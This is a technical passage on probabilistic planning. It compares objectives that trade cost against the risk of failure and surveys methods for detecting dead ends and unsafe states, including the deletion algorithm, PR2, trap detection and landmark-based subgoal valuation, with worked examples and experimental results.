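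A weakness of these criteria is that they allow no trade between cost and probability. Crispino's dissertation on such trades, *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta* (2023), gives the example of a traveler who leaves for the airport days before the flight because leaving earlier always slightly improves the chance of catching it. Freire and Delgado describe a person who can cross a river above a waterfall by swimming or by walking 10,000 meters to a bridge. Walking part of the way and then swimming might be almost as safe, but a planner that puts probability first always chooses the bridge.

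The strict priority can also require a lot of computation. Kolobov and colleagues found that solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster on all their test problems, with the largest speedup on those where a safe policy existed.

### Limiting the chance of failure

Another approach is to set a limit on risk and minimize cost within it. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) does this by allowing only policies that fail with probability at most ε. The planner can choose A if ε is at least 0.1, but has to choose B if ε is 0.

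For limits in between, the best policy is random. With ε = 0.05, the planner can toss a fair coin between A and B, which gives a 5% chance of failure and an average cost of about 11.5 over successful runs, compared with 20 for B alone. Otsubo shows that the optimal solution is, in general, a lottery of this kind over ordinary policies. The coin toss meets the limit on average, but half of the runs carry a 10% risk, so a designer who wants every run to stay within the limit has to forbid it.

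A limit may also be impossible to meet, either from the start or after unlucky outcomes during execution. In states where the required probability of success is attainable, the policy in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimizes cost subject to that requirement. In all other states, it first raises the probability of success.

### A bonus for reaching the goal

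Freire and Delgado's GUBS criterion (goals with utility-based semantics) scores each run and maximizes the expected score. A run with total cost C scores u(C), a utility that falls as the cost rises, plus a bonus K if it reaches the goal. Unlike a sum of costs, u is bounded, so cost can change a run's score by only a limited amount.

Take u(C) = exp(−C/10), with zero utility for a failed run and K = 1. Then:

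- A scores 0.9 × (exp(−0.2) + 1) ≈ 1.64.
- B scores exp(−2) + 1 ≈ 1.14.

The planner chooses A, although every successful run scores more than every failed one. It has to weigh all the runs a policy could produce, and A scores enough above B when it succeeds to outweigh its risk of failure. B is the better choice only if K exceeds about 6. A planner can therefore recognize every dead end, give it the worst possible score, and still correctly choose a policy that risks reaching one.

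GUBS does limit how far this can go. Freire and Delgado prove that a planner can prefer a policy with goal probability P′ to one with a higher goal probability P only if

P′/P > K / (K + R),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest values of u. In the example R = 1, so K = 1 guarantees at least half of the best attainable goal probability. With K = 9 the ratio has to exceed 0.9, which rules out A whatever the two policies cost. To protect a lead of 0.9 over 0.89, K = 89 is enough.

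Crispino, Freire and Delgado use such ratios to compare objectives in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*. The lexicographic criteria guarantee a ratio of 1, so they never give up any goal probability. GUBS and a relaxed version of MCMP can guarantee any ratio the designer chooses, on every problem. A fixed D or γ does not guarantee any ratio. Crispino's dissertation proves this with a problem in which the route to the goal costs more than D, so heading straight for a dead end looks no worse.

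The guarantee is a worst case, and results are often much better. In Freire and Delgado's river experiments, K = 1 guaranteed a goal probability of only 0.5, but the policies achieved more than 0.96. With the strongest current, however, GUBS reached the goal less often than discounting or a finite penalty did at the same average cost. The gap shrank when u fell more slowly with cost, so the designer still has to choose a sensible scale for cost.

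Under GUBS, the best action also depends on the cost the agent has already accumulated, which an ordinary policy can't take into account because it depends only on the current state. If the agent chooses between A and B after accumulating a cost of 20, A scores about 1.00 and B about 1.02, so it should now choose B, the safer option. The bonus is as large as before, but being quick now saves little utility. Exact algorithms therefore have to track the accumulated cost, and *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* treats this as a drawback of the criterion.

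### Matching the objective to the task

| Objective | When it selects B | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost, infinite for failure | Always | A safe policy exists and safety is worth any price |
| Discounted cost | γ above about 0.994 | Costs later in time really do matter less |
| Finite penalty D | D above 182 | Failure has a known price, such as a lost parcel |
| MaxProb | Always | Only success matters |
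| Highest probability, then lowest cost | Always | Failure is catastrophic and time is plentiful |
| Failure limit ε | Always if ε = 0, in some runs if ε is between 0 and 0.1 | A contract or safety rule sets the acceptable risk |
| GUBS with bonus K | K above about 6 | The planner must trade cost for risk, within a guaranteed limit, on many different problems |

A designer has reason to avoid a penalty when no one can put a number on the cost of failure, and to avoid strict priority when small differences in risk don't matter. A quick way to test any objective is to write down two policies like A and B with realistic numbers and check which one scores better under it.

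### Applying the objective to a subgoal

Planning through subgoals requires choosing which goal the objective refers to. If it refers to the current subgoal, any state in which that subgoal holds counts as a success.

Even the most cautious objective can then choose the risky route. In the s0 problem, the short and long routes are equally good under MaxProb, and the lexicographic criteria choose the short one because it has a lower cost, although it later fails half the time. No penalty for missing the subgoal, however large, changes this choice, because both routes always reach the subgoal. If the penalty D is for missing the final goal instead, any value above 3 is enough to make the long route the better choice, since the long route has a cost of 3 and the short one has an expected cost of 2 + 0.5D.

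The planner can correct this by scoring each exit state on what the agent can still achieve from there. Under MaxProb, it can replace Vᵢ(y) with P*(y) in the recursion for a chain of policies and choose the policy with the highest result. With a finite penalty, it should add the expected remaining cost from the exit state, including any later penalty, to the cost of the stage. If the subgoal is a landmark and these values are exact, the result is as good as planning for the final goal directly. In practice, the planner usually has to estimate these values.

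The same values can be used to divide a failure limit among stages. A stage's loss is the average amount by which it lowers P*. The losses of all the stages add up to the difference between P*(s₀) and the planner's actual probability of success. If a safe policy exists and the whole task may fail with probability ε, each of k stages can therefore lose up to ε/k. In the s0 problem, the short route loses 0.5 in the first stage, where the mistake occurs, and nothing in the second.

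With GUBS, the planner has to carry the accumulated cost from one subgoal to the next. If it resets the cost to zero at each subgoal, it will choose A again even after a cost of 20 has accumulated, when it should have switched to B. The guarantee also weakens if the planner applies it to each subgoal separately. With K = 9, each stage keeps at least 90% of the best attainable probability of reaching its own subgoal. Over ten stages that could each have been certain to succeed, this guarantees only a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, probability of completing all ten.

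## Finding dead ends and unsafe states before acting

To score an exit state on what the agent can still achieve from there, a planner has to know at least whether that state is safe. If the model is small enough to list every state, a short algorithm finds all the unsafe ones before the agent acts. For larger models, the planner has to use methods that find only some of them.

### Deleting dangerous actions until nothing changes

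Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, give such an algorithm for models that list the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. The missing probabilities make no difference here, because whether a policy reaches the goal with probability 1 depends only on which outcomes are possible. The algorithm starts with an empty set of bad states and repeats two steps:

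1. In every state outside the bad set, delete each action that has at least one possible outcome inside it.
2. Add to the bad set every state from which no path of remaining actions leads to the goal. A path counts even if it needs a lucky outcome at every step.

It stops when a round adds no new state.

In the s0 problem, d denotes the dead end. In the first round the bad set is empty, so the algorithm deletes nothing. It then adds d to the bad set, because d is the only state with no path to the goal. In the second round it deletes the only action in u, because that action may lead to d. This leaves u with no path to the goal, so the algorithm adds u to the bad set. In the third round it deletes "short", which leads to u. The start state still has a path to the goal through m and v, so the algorithm adds nothing and stops, with only the safe route left.

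The first round finds exactly the dead ends, because every action is still available and a state is kept if any possible path from it reaches the goal. The later rounds work backwards from the dead ends to the other unsafe states, such as u, which a planner that stopped after one round would keep.

Steinmetz (2022), in *Conflict-Driven Learning in AI Planning State-Space Search*, states that a probabilistic problem and its all-outcomes determinization have exactly the same dead ends. Hofmann and Geffner write that a state can be a dead end in the original problem but not in the determinization. Both claims are correct because Hofmann and Geffner call every unsafe state a dead end. State u is a dead end only in their sense, since a planner that can choose outcomes can reach the goal from it.

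Hofmann and Geffner prove that the algorithm finds every unsafe state and no others. The argument has two halves:

- The algorithm never adds a safe state. Take a safe state and a policy that is certain to reach the goal from it. Every state this policy may visit is also safe. For one of them to be the first to enter the bad set, it would have to lose its path to the goal. But the policy's own actions provide a path, and none of them leads into the bad set before one of these states is in it.
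- Every state left at the end is safe. Each has a path to the goal, and no remaining action can lead into the bad set. Let the agent always take the first action of a shortest remaining path. It then always has some chance of getting closer to the goal and can never leave the safe states, so it reaches the goal with probability 1.

The second half also yields a safe policy. Staying among the safe states would not be enough, because an agent could drive back and forth between two towns with spare tires forever and never reach its goal.

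### When the start state is unsafe

On the version of the driving map where C has no spares, the algorithm deletes both of the driver's first moves, because driving to either A or C may end with a flat tire there. The start state then has no path left and joins the bad set. This is correct, but it gives the driver no reason to prefer the long road, which is twice as likely to succeed as the short one.

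The planner then needs the goal probabilities. The basic method, value iteration, starts by setting the value of every goal state to 1 and every other state to 0. It then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average value of the next state under the best action. In the s0 problem this gives 0.5 for u and 1 for v, m and s0. The values rise towards P*, but the planner has to store every reachable state.

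Heuristic search can avoid part of that work. It starts instead from an upper bound, which is 1 for every state that the planner has not yet shown to be a dead end, and explores only the actions that look best under the current bounds. If an action turns out to be worse than an alternative, the search can ignore whatever lies beyond it. Steinmetz and colleagues tested several such algorithms. One, LRTDP, runs simulated trials from the start state, updates the states along the way, and marks a state as solved once its value and the values of the states below it have settled.

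Cycles can stop a state's upper bound from falling. For example, if a state has an action that does nothing, its upper bound stays at 1 because the action always leads back to a state with a value of 1. Kolobov and colleagues' method, FRET, merges the states of such a cycle into one, keeps only the actions that lead out of it, and searches again. Steinmetz and colleagues changed FRET to merge only the cycles that the current policy would enter. With LRTDP alone, their version solved 96 of 164 problems with cycles, while the original FRET and value iteration each solved 81.

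A planner often doesn't need the exact probability of success. To decide whether a state offers at least a 90% chance, it can keep a lower bound as well as an upper bound and stop as soon as the lower bound reaches 0.9 or the upper bound falls below it. In the experiments on problems without cycles, when searches kept both bounds, very low and very high target probabilities were mostly easier to handle than those in between.

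### What exact answers cost

Each round of the deletion algorithm needs one backward search from the goal, and each round except the last adds at least one state. The work therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of states times the number of transitions. The algorithm is fast for a few thousand states, but a problem with 100 independent yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states.

Deciding whether a state is a dead end is PSPACE-complete, because it means deciding whether the determinized problem has a solution from that state. Deciding whether a state is unsafe is harder still. Hofmann and Geffner point out that finding a policy certain to succeed is EXP-hard, so no method can do it in polynomial time on every problem. A planner for large problems therefore needs tests that are quick but incomplete, or methods that may be slow.

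### Testing a state in a simplified problem

The most common quick test ignores delete effects. An action normally makes some facts true and others false. For example, driving from A to B makes "the car is in B" true and "the car is in A" false. In the simplified problem, nothing ever becomes false. To test a state, the planner does the following:

1. Start with the facts that hold in the state.
2. For every action whose preconditions are all in the collection, add everything that any of its outcomes makes true.
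3. Repeat until nothing new appears.
4. If part of the goal is still missing, report a dead end.

The collection can only grow, so the test takes polynomial time however far away the goal is. It is also sound, meaning it never reports a dead end that isn't one. Any real route to the goal also works in the simplified problem, because every action has at least as many facts available there. A car with a flat tire in A fails the test, because no available action can make "the tires are good" true.

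The test misses some dead ends because it ignores that resources run out. In an example from Steinmetz, a rover has to collect rock samples in two areas and return to its base. Each drive between two places uses one unit of battery, and the battery holds at most two. Suppose the rover is at the base with one unit left and no samples. It needs at least three drives, so this is a dead end. In the simplified problem, however, the rover still has one unit after every drive, and it still counts as being at the base after it leaves. It can therefore visit both areas and meet the goal, so the test detects the dead end only once the battery is empty.

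A related test does better if the planner treats the battery as a budget. It computes a lower bound on the battery units still needed and reports a dead end if the bound exceeds the units left. Even the simplified problem requires the rover to drive once into each area, so the bound is two units, and the rover has only one. LM-cut is a widely used way to compute such a bound from landmarks.

A more accurate test tracks which combinations of facts can hold together instead of treating each fact separately. Another, merge-and-shrink, builds a smaller model by grouping states that behave alike, and it finds every dead end if the model's size is not limited. But no test that uses only the determinized problem can detect u, because u is not a dead end there.

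Steinmetz and colleagues measured how much these tests help on 925 problems without cycles, most of which had a limited budget. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem to compute the highest possible probability of reaching the goal. The table shows how many problems two of the planners solved.

| Dead-end test | Value iteration | LRTDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 546 | 581 |
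| LM-cut | 658 | 718 |
| Merge-and-shrink with a size limit | 627 | 661 |
| Merge-and-shrink without a limit | 533 | 555 |

Both planners solved fewer problems with the complete test than with no test, because building the smaller model often used up the time or memory. LM-cut misses some dead ends but takes little computation. It helped especially in a version of the exploding blocks domain with a limited budget, where LRTDP visited about 118,000 states on an average problem without a test and about 1,400 with LM-cut.

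These gains depend on the type of problem. On the 164 problems with cycles and no budget, a simple test that ignores delete effects raised LRTDP's total only from 96 to 105. The whole gain came from nine of the fifteen exploding blocks problems. In most other domains, the test removed few states or none.

### Turning one dead end into many

Checking states for dead ends one at a time repeats a lot of work. A car stuck in A with a flat tire, for example, is stuck whatever the weather and wherever the other cars are. SixthSense, a method by Kolobov and colleagues, finds the facts that make a state a dead end and turns them into a rule that covers every state where those facts hold.

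The planner PR2 generalizes dead ends in the same way, as Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2023) explain in *PRP Rebooted*. It starts with a state that the test reports as a dead end and lets one variable take any value. If the test still reports a dead end, the variable is irrelevant and the planner leaves it open. Otherwise, the planner restores the old value. After trying every variable, it has a partial description such as "the car is in A and has a flat tire". Every state that matches this description is treated as a dead end, whatever values the other variables have.

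Because the test is sound, the rule is too, but the rule's quality depends on the test. If a failed search shows that a state is a dead end and the test can't confirm it, as with the rover at the base, this procedure has nothing to generalize. A different order of the variables may also lead to a different rule.

SixthSense uses a classical planner to guide its search for rules and checks them with a stronger test based on pairs of facts. Steinmetz and colleagues compared their results on exploding blocks with those Kolobov and colleagues had published for FRET with SixthSense. Both planners solved six problems. FRET with SixthSense visited fewer states on the large ones, which suggests that its rules detect more dead ends than the simple test does. It was slower on the largest problem, but the two groups used different computers.

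### Forbidding actions instead of states

Knowing that a state is a dead end is of little use once the agent is in it, so PR2 and its predecessor PRP translate each rule into a list of actions to avoid. They use regression to work out what must be true before an action for a certain result to be possible afterwards. These conditions are the action's preconditions plus any part of the result that the outcome doesn't bring about.

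Suppose the car may carry a spare, and the planner has learned the rule "in A, flat tire, no spare on board". One outcome of driving from the start to A is a flat tire on arrival. This outcome matches the rule if the car was at the start with good tires and no spare. The planner therefore forbids the drive to A in every state that fits that description, but a car with a spare can still go to A. Muise and colleagues call a partial description paired with an action in this way a forbidden state-action pair.

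If every action in a state is forbidden, the state is unsafe, and the planner can treat it like a newly found dead end. In the s0 problem, d rules out the only action in u, so u is unsafe, and that rules out "short". The deletion algorithm uses the same steps, but here each step can apply to a large group of states at once, and the planner takes these steps only where it searches.

PR2 combines this with ordinary classical planning:

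1. It finds a plan for the determinized problem, avoiding the forbidden actions it knows of.
2. It lists the states that the plan's actions could lead to if they turned out differently.
3. It takes a state from the list. If part of its solution already covers that state, it reuses that part. Otherwise it plans from there and adds any new states to the list.
4. If it finds no plan from a state, it records a dead end, generalizes it if possible, and works out the forbidden pairs.
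5. When the list is empty, it checks whether the whole solution is safe. If not, it starts again with the forbidden pairs it has collected.

In step 4 the planner also "poisons" the state from which it reached the dead end, along with everything it has added below that state. This means it marks them and ignores them for the rest of the pass. Further work on them would be wasted because the next pass will not take the same action from that state.

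PR2 also uses this knowledge earlier, in two ways. Before it accepts a plan, it checks whether any action in the plan could lead directly to a recognizable dead end. If one could, PR2 records the danger and looks for another plan. PR2 also adds a penalty to its distance estimate for each action that may be forbidden by the time the agent needs it. It doesn't rule these actions out altogether, because the conditions that forbid them may no longer hold by then, and ruling them out could make the planner mistake a safe state for a dead end.

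Muise and colleagues compared PR2 with four other planners on 800 problems from 18 domains, with an hour and 4 GB of memory per problem. Each planner's score was the sum of the fractions of problems it solved in each domain, so a perfect score is 18. PR2 scored 17.75, PRP 13.65, and the other three between 8.23 and 11.34. The largest difference from PRP was in the tidyup domain, where PR2 solved all ten problems and PRP none. In spiky tireworld PR2 solved all 11 problems and PRP one, and in the miner domain PR2 solved all 51 and PRP about a quarter.

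Switching off individual features lowered PR2's score. It fell by 2.84 without the penalty for forbidden actions, by 1.57 without the look to the side of each plan, and by 0.74 without poisoning. The loss without poisoning came entirely from a single domain.

PR2 eventually finds a safe policy if one exists. When every route is risky, it has the same weakness as the deletion algorithm, because it forbids each action that could lead to a dead end, however small the chance. If the start state is unsafe, PR2 returns the best incomplete solution it has found, though another policy might succeed more often. The comparison left out ten problems that had no safe solution. Steinmetz and colleagues note the same limit in a probabilistic version of PRP, which finds the highest goal probability only when that probability is 1.

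Hofmann and Geffner use a different method to avoid large state spaces. They run the deletion algorithm on a few small problems from a domain, learn a short description of the unsafe states, and apply it to larger problems from the same domain. In their islands domain, where a person can reach the goal by swimming, which risks drowning, or by crossing a bridge, the learned rule amounts to never risking death. The rules worked on every test problem in 7 of 12 domains.

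Describing dangerous moves instead of dangerous states also helped here. In triangle tireworld, rules about states solved only the training problem, while rules about moves solved all ten problems. In ordinary tireworld, switching to moves raised the number of problems solved from 7 to 980 of 980, but in spiky tireworld the number fell from 36 to 17 of 170. A rule learned this way is certain to be right only for the training problems. Hofmann and Geffner proved by hand that some of the policies work on every solvable problem in their domain. Relying on such a rule elsewhere requires a similar proof or a separate check.

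### Traps

In some dead ends, the agent can still act. Suppose a one-way road leads into a group of three towns that are connected to each other but have no road out. A car there can drive between the towns forever and never reach the goal. Such a group of states is called a trap, meaning that it contains no goal state and no outcome of any action leads out of it.

To find traps, a planner can start with a list of short descriptions that rule out the goal, such as "the car is in town F". It then removes a description if some action may lead from a state that matches it to a state that matches nothing on the list. Each removal may mean that another description has to go, so the planner repeats the check until the list stops changing. If "in F", "in G" and "in H" remain, every state that matches one of them is a dead end.

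The method can find only traps that its descriptions are detailed enough to express. If getting stuck depends on the car's town, its fuel and its cargo together, descriptions that mention only two facts at a time will miss it. Longer descriptions catch more, but their number grows quickly. The method also can't find states like u, since an agent can leave u for the goal with luck. (The "traps" in FRET's name are something else. They are cycles in which a policy might keep going round although a way out exists.)

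Traps combine well with other tests. If a group of states contains no goal and every way out leads to a state that another test has shown to be a dead end, every state in the group is also a dead end.

### Learning from a failed search

The rules so far depend on a test that recognizes the first dead end. Steinmetz shows how a planner can improve this test when it fails. The idea comes from programs that solve logic puzzles, which find and record the cause of each contradiction they run into to avoid repeating the mistake.

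In planning, the equivalent of a contradiction is a dead end that the test failed to detect. The search finds one when it has explored everything reachable from a state without reaching a goal. The planner then extends the test to recognize that state, for example by adding a trap or tracking another combination of facts. The extended test usually recognizes similar states too.

In Steinmetz's example, the rover starts in area 1 with two units of battery. The search first sends it to the base and back, which empties the battery. After trying the few things the rover can still do, the search knows that it is stuck, and the planner records the first of three rules:

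- The rover can't succeed if it is away from the base with an empty battery.
- It can't succeed if it has not collected sample 1, is not in area 1 and has fewer than two units of battery.
- The same holds for sample 2 and area 2.

The first rule applies immediately to another branch, where the rover has driven from the base to area 2 instead. Together the three rules cover 15 dead ends that the search would otherwise have explored. After learning a rule, the search can also jump back past every earlier state that the rule covers, instead of trying the remaining actions in each.

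The same approach works in a probabilistic problem, because it has the same dead ends as the determinized problem. The main drawback is that the planner learns only from dead ends that its search has entered and fully explored. In problems with cycles, the search may also stop refining its estimates once they change very little, before it has explored enough to learn from some of the dead ends it has encountered.

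Steinmetz tested the method on computing the highest probability of reaching the goal. On 180 problems with scarce resources and an uncertain road map, a planner that started with no dead-end test solved 93 without learning and 148 when it learned traps. For a planner that started with a strong ready-made test, learning raised the total only from 153 to 159. On 1,092 competition problems with a limited budget, learning raised the total from 651 to 703 for the planner with no test but lowered it from 722 to 709 for the one with the strong test. On problems with cycles, learning traps made almost no difference.

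A version that learned combinations of facts often visited far fewer states, sometimes orders of magnitude fewer. But extending and running its dead-end test took so long that it was often slower overall, sometimes ten times slower. It solved 78 of the 180 resource problems, ten fewer than the same planner without learning. The number of states avoided is therefore a poor measure of a dead-end test unless it is considered together with the time spent on testing.

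### Using the results in a subgoal planner

If the planner can find all unsafe states and the start state is safe, it should delete every action that may lead to an unsafe state before it searches for the first subgoal. Each subgoal search then uses only the remaining actions, so the final goal is certain to remain reachable wherever the search leaves the agent. In the s0 problem, the search can no longer choose the short route, even though it looks no further than the subgoal.

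Safe exit states are enough to make Sequential-Plan work if the subgoals are landmarks and the planner records which ones have already held. From any safe exit state, some policy made up of the remaining actions is certain to reach the final goal, and so to reach every landmark that has not yet held. A base planner that always finds such a policy when one exists will therefore never get stuck, even if the landmarks are listed in a poor order.

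If the test is sound but incomplete, the planner can still delete the actions that the test identifies as dangerous. This never removes a safe route, but some unsafe exit states may remain. If the start state is unsafe, the planner shouldn't delete actions just because they may fail, since that could leave it with none. It can still assign a value of 0 to every dead end it detects, stop searching there, and compare the other exit states by their estimated probability of reaching the goal.

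Testing only whether the agent can reach the next subgoal can miss the risk that it later fails to reach the final goal. On the driving map, "the car is in A or C" and "the car is in B or D" are both landmarks. A car in A with good tires is certain to reach B, and this satisfies the second landmark even if the car arrives with a flat tire. The test therefore finds no risk in A, although the car gets from there to its destination only half the time. Running the deletion algorithm with the next subgoal as its goal has the same flaw.

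The test can also be too strict. In the firework example, a planner that treats an unreachable subgoal as a dead end would not light the fuse, because it can't relight the match afterwards.

Testing against the next subgoal also saves little computation, because the test that ignores delete effects runs in polynomial time for a distant goal as well as a near one. Rules about the final goal stay valid for the whole task, so the planner can reuse them in later stages, while rules about a subgoal may be wrong once the planner moves on to the next one.

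PR2 already works partly this way. When an action has an outcome its plan didn't assume, PR2 first tries to get back to the conditions the rest of the plan needs, and plans for the final goal only if that fails. Those conditions serve as a temporary subgoal. The search for a way to reach them must still avoid the forbidden pairs, which Muise and colleagues derive from dead ends for the final goal.

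## Choosing subgoals and exit states that keep the goal reachable

Deleting dangerous actions protects the final goal by limiting what the planner may do on its way to a subgoal. The planner can get the same protection by changing the subgoal so that only harmless ways of achieving it count. If every way carries some risk, the planner can compare them by the chance of reaching the final goal after each one.

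### Removing the harmful part of a subgoal

The simplest repair is to restrict the subgoal φ to safe states, replacing it with "φ holds and the state is safe". In the s0 problem, φ holds in u and v, but only v is safe. The repaired subgoal is therefore "be in v", and the short route no longer achieves it.

On the first driving map, either of the driver's first moves is certain to achieve the landmark "the car is in A or C", so a planner that looks no further than this landmark may pick A. Every state in A is unsafe, so the repaired landmark is "the car is in C". B is safe only with good tires, so the next landmark, "the car is in B or D", becomes "the car is in D, or in B with good tires".

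Chan describes the same trap on the 15-town map of triangle tireworld. One of its landmarks is "the car is in town 7, 10 or 13", but the problem arises earlier, at the first landmark. The quickest way to achieve that one is to drive from town 1 to town 3, which is unsafe but not an immediate dead end. A filter that removes only dead ends would keep town 3, just as it would keep u. Chan recommends landmarks that neither contain dead ends nor lead to them. Taken literally, that is too strict, because a bad choice can lead from a safe state to a dead end. The planner needs to remove only the states from which every policy risks reaching a dead end.

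A repaired landmark may no longer be a landmark, because a run through u can, with luck, reach the goal without visiting v. But a safe policy visits only safe states, so it achieves the repaired version whenever it achieves the original. So if the landmark has not yet held and no policy is certain to achieve the repaired version, the agent's current state is unsafe.

The repair works less well when the start state is unsafe. Suppose one action leads to a safe exit state half the time and to a dead end otherwise, while another always leads to an exit state from which the chance of reaching the final goal is 90%. Only the first action can achieve the repaired subgoal, although the second is much more likely to lead to the final goal.

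### Valuing exit states by what comes next

The graded version keeps every exit state x and assigns it a value W(x) = P*(x), the best probability of reaching the final goal from x. At each stage, the planner looks for the policy that maximizes the expected W of its exit state, counting runs that never achieve the subgoal as 0. It uses speed only to break ties.

If the subgoal is a landmark that has not yet held, this choice loses nothing compared with planning for the final goal directly. The proof has two halves:

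- No policy does better. Every successful run has to achieve the landmark in some exit state x, and from x no policy succeeds with probability above W(x). A policy's overall chance of success is therefore at most the expected W of its exit state.
- Some policy does equally well. The agent can follow the stage policy with the highest expected W until the landmark holds, and then switch to the best policy for the final goal from wherever it is.

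The best expected W therefore equals P* of the stage's starting state. In the s0 problem, W(u) = 0.5 and W(v) = 1, so the planner takes the long route and P*(s0) = 1.

If every successful path meets the landmarks φ₁, …, φₖ in that one order, the planner can work out W one stage at a time, starting from the goal. Write Wᵢ(x) for the value of a state x in which φᵢ first holds, with Wₖ(x) = 1. Then

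Wᵢ₋₁(x) = max over π of Σ Pr(π first achieves φᵢ in y, starting from x) × Wᵢ(y).

By the argument above, each step gives the true MaxProb value, and so does the whole chain. The table applies this to the driver's first move, on the original map and on the version where C has no spares.

| Exit state or move | C has spares | C has no spares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W(in A, good tires) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
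| W(in A, flat tire) | 0 | 0 |
| W(in C, good tires) | 1 | 1 |
| W(in C, flat tire) | 1 | 0 |
| Expected W of driving to A | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected W of driving to C | 1 | 0.5 |

On the second map no move is safe, and the planner still picks the better road.

The order must be fixed because the recursion assumes that φᵢ still has to happen after φᵢ₋₁. If φᵢ may already have held, the agent doesn't need to achieve it again, and the recursion undervalues states from which the agent can't do so. With the landmarks of the firework problem in the wrong order, the recursion would give a value of 0 to a state where the fuse is burning and the match has burnt out. A planner without a fixed order can add a record of past landmarks to the state, which restores the result but multiplies the number of states.

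### What the values cost

Computing W adds back some of the search that the subgoals saved. In the earlier example with four evenly spaced subgoals, the divided search examined 108 possibilities, compared with 531,441 for a direct search, but it continued from only one exit state per stage. To compute W exactly, the planner has to run a stage search of 27 possibilities from every exit state it may reach.

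With 100 exit states after each of the first three stages, the planner runs 301 searches and examines 8,127 possibilities, about 1/65 as many as in the direct search. If every stage search instead ends in 27 new exit states, the planner runs 1 + 27 + 729 + 19,683 searches and examines 551,880 possibilities, slightly more than without subgoals. The saving therefore depends on having few exit states, or many that the planner can treat alike. A good subgoal specifies the facts that matter later, such as the state of the tires, and leaves open only those that don't.

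Most planners will have to estimate W. If no estimate is off by more than e, a stage can lose up to 2e, because the planner may overrate the exit states of a worse policy by e and underrate those of a better one by e. Over ten stages, the loss is at most 18e, because the last stage needs no estimate. To guarantee a loss below five percentage points, the planner needs every estimate to be within about 0.3 points of the true value. This is a worst case, and errors of similar size in the same direction do much less harm.

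*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses a substitute that takes much less computation, in a related setting where a small automaton tracks an agent's progress through a task. It combines the estimated value of completing the current subtask with a value for the next stage that does not depend on the state in which the subtask ends. This is enough to compare subtasks that lead to different stages, but not to distinguish u from v. Both would get the same next-stage value, so the short route would again look as good as the long one.

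### Choosing the order

Suppose an agent must collect one parcel from an east dock and one from a west dock, ten steps apart, and the wind carries its boat to either dock with equal probability. If the agent first collects the parcel at the dock where it lands, it walks ten steps. If it always collects the east parcel first, it walks ten steps after landing in the east and twenty after landing in the west, for an average of 15. Always collecting the west parcel first also averages 15 steps.

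The order also affects the risk. If each walk between the docks has a 10% chance of ending in a dead end, the flexible agent succeeds 90% of the time, while an agent with either fixed order succeeds 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 85.5% of the time. Choosing different exit states within a stage can't make up for this, because the fixed order forces an extra walk half the time.

Even when every action has a certain outcome, the best order may depend on how the agent achieves each landmark. In one of Chan's examples, each of two landmarks holds in two different states, and neither order is better until the planner has settled on a policy for each landmark. His planner, LAMP (landmark-assisted Monte Carlo planning), therefore chooses the order during planning. From the landmarks whose required predecessors have already held, it picks the one after which its simulated runs did best on the final goal.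 LAMP keeps one average for each combination of remaining landmarks and next choice, regardless of the exit state. In the parcel problem, it would average results from the east dock and the west dock together.

Respecting the order constraints between landmarks does little to prevent dead ends. Wang, Baier and McIlraith, in *Viewing Landmarks as Temporally Extended Goals*, turn each constraint into a small automaton that enters a failure state when a plan breaks it, so that a planner can discard such plans early. They left this pruning out of their experiments because no sequence of actions can break the constraints that the planner LAMA finds. An agent can therefore obey all of these constraints and still reach a dead end.

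The automata helped in a different way, by making the distance estimate cover all the landmarks and the final goal together. The new planner solved 584 competition problems and LAMA solved 551. The whole lead came from one domain, where the new planner solved 48 problems and LAMA solved 3. LAMA solved slightly more in the other 20 domains.

### Sharing out the permitted risk

If the whole task has a 5% risk limit, each of ten equal stages can have a risk of about 0.5%, but real stages are rarely equal. If one stage can't get below 3%, the other nine have to share the remaining 2%, or about 0.2% each. A planner that capped every stage at 0.5% would wrongly report that the task is impossible.

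The planner can carry a stage's unused risk budget over to later stages. If the first stage uses 0.1%, the remaining nine can use about 0.54% each. The planner must not restore the full budget after each successful stage, even if the agent is in a safe state, because the risks of the stages add up.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to divide the allowed probability of failure among the subtasks. Each subtask has its own agent, which learns a policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Each subtask also has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a required success probability p. The agent meets the requirement if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p.

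If one subtask's exit set overlaps another's entry set, the exit set must lie entirely inside the entry set, so that the next agent can start from any state where the previous one may stop. A small high-level model then treats each subtask as a single action that succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails permanently. Neary and colleagues prove that if every agent meets its requirement, the real system reaches the goal with at least the probability the model predicts.

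The guarantee replaces W(x) with a lower bound that holds for every exit state, a cautious choice that can hide a better option. If one agent has to start from both u and v, its p can be at most 0.5, and the model rates the short and long routes equally. A designer can avoid this by making "reach u" and "reach v" separate subtasks, and the model will then choose v.

An optimization program finds the smallest requirements that would meet a given target for the whole task. After each round of training, it solves the problem again with the success rates measured so far. If an agent has used up its training allowance, the program treats that agent's measured rate as the highest it will reach.

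In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a labyrinth with a 95% chance of success, although each action went wrong 10% of the time and some rooms contained lava. The program first chose the shortest route, which leads through the lava rooms. It required the agent to cross the upper lava room with a success probability of 0.97, but the agent reached only 0.88. The program then switched to a route of five subtasks that avoids the lava and required a success probability of 0.99 on each, which gives about 0.95 overall (0.99⁵). The combined system met the target.

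Training took fewer than two million steps, compared with roughly thirty million for a single agent that learned the whole task. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because the single agent did not know the entry and exit states.

The experiments don't establish the success rate that the theorem needs. That rate must hold from the worst entry state, but the program measured an average over 300 runs from randomly chosen entry states. If one entry state in fifty always fails, the average can still be 98%. Even with a single entry state, an agent that fails 1% of the time will complete 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence takes about 600 runs without a failure for each of the ten stages.

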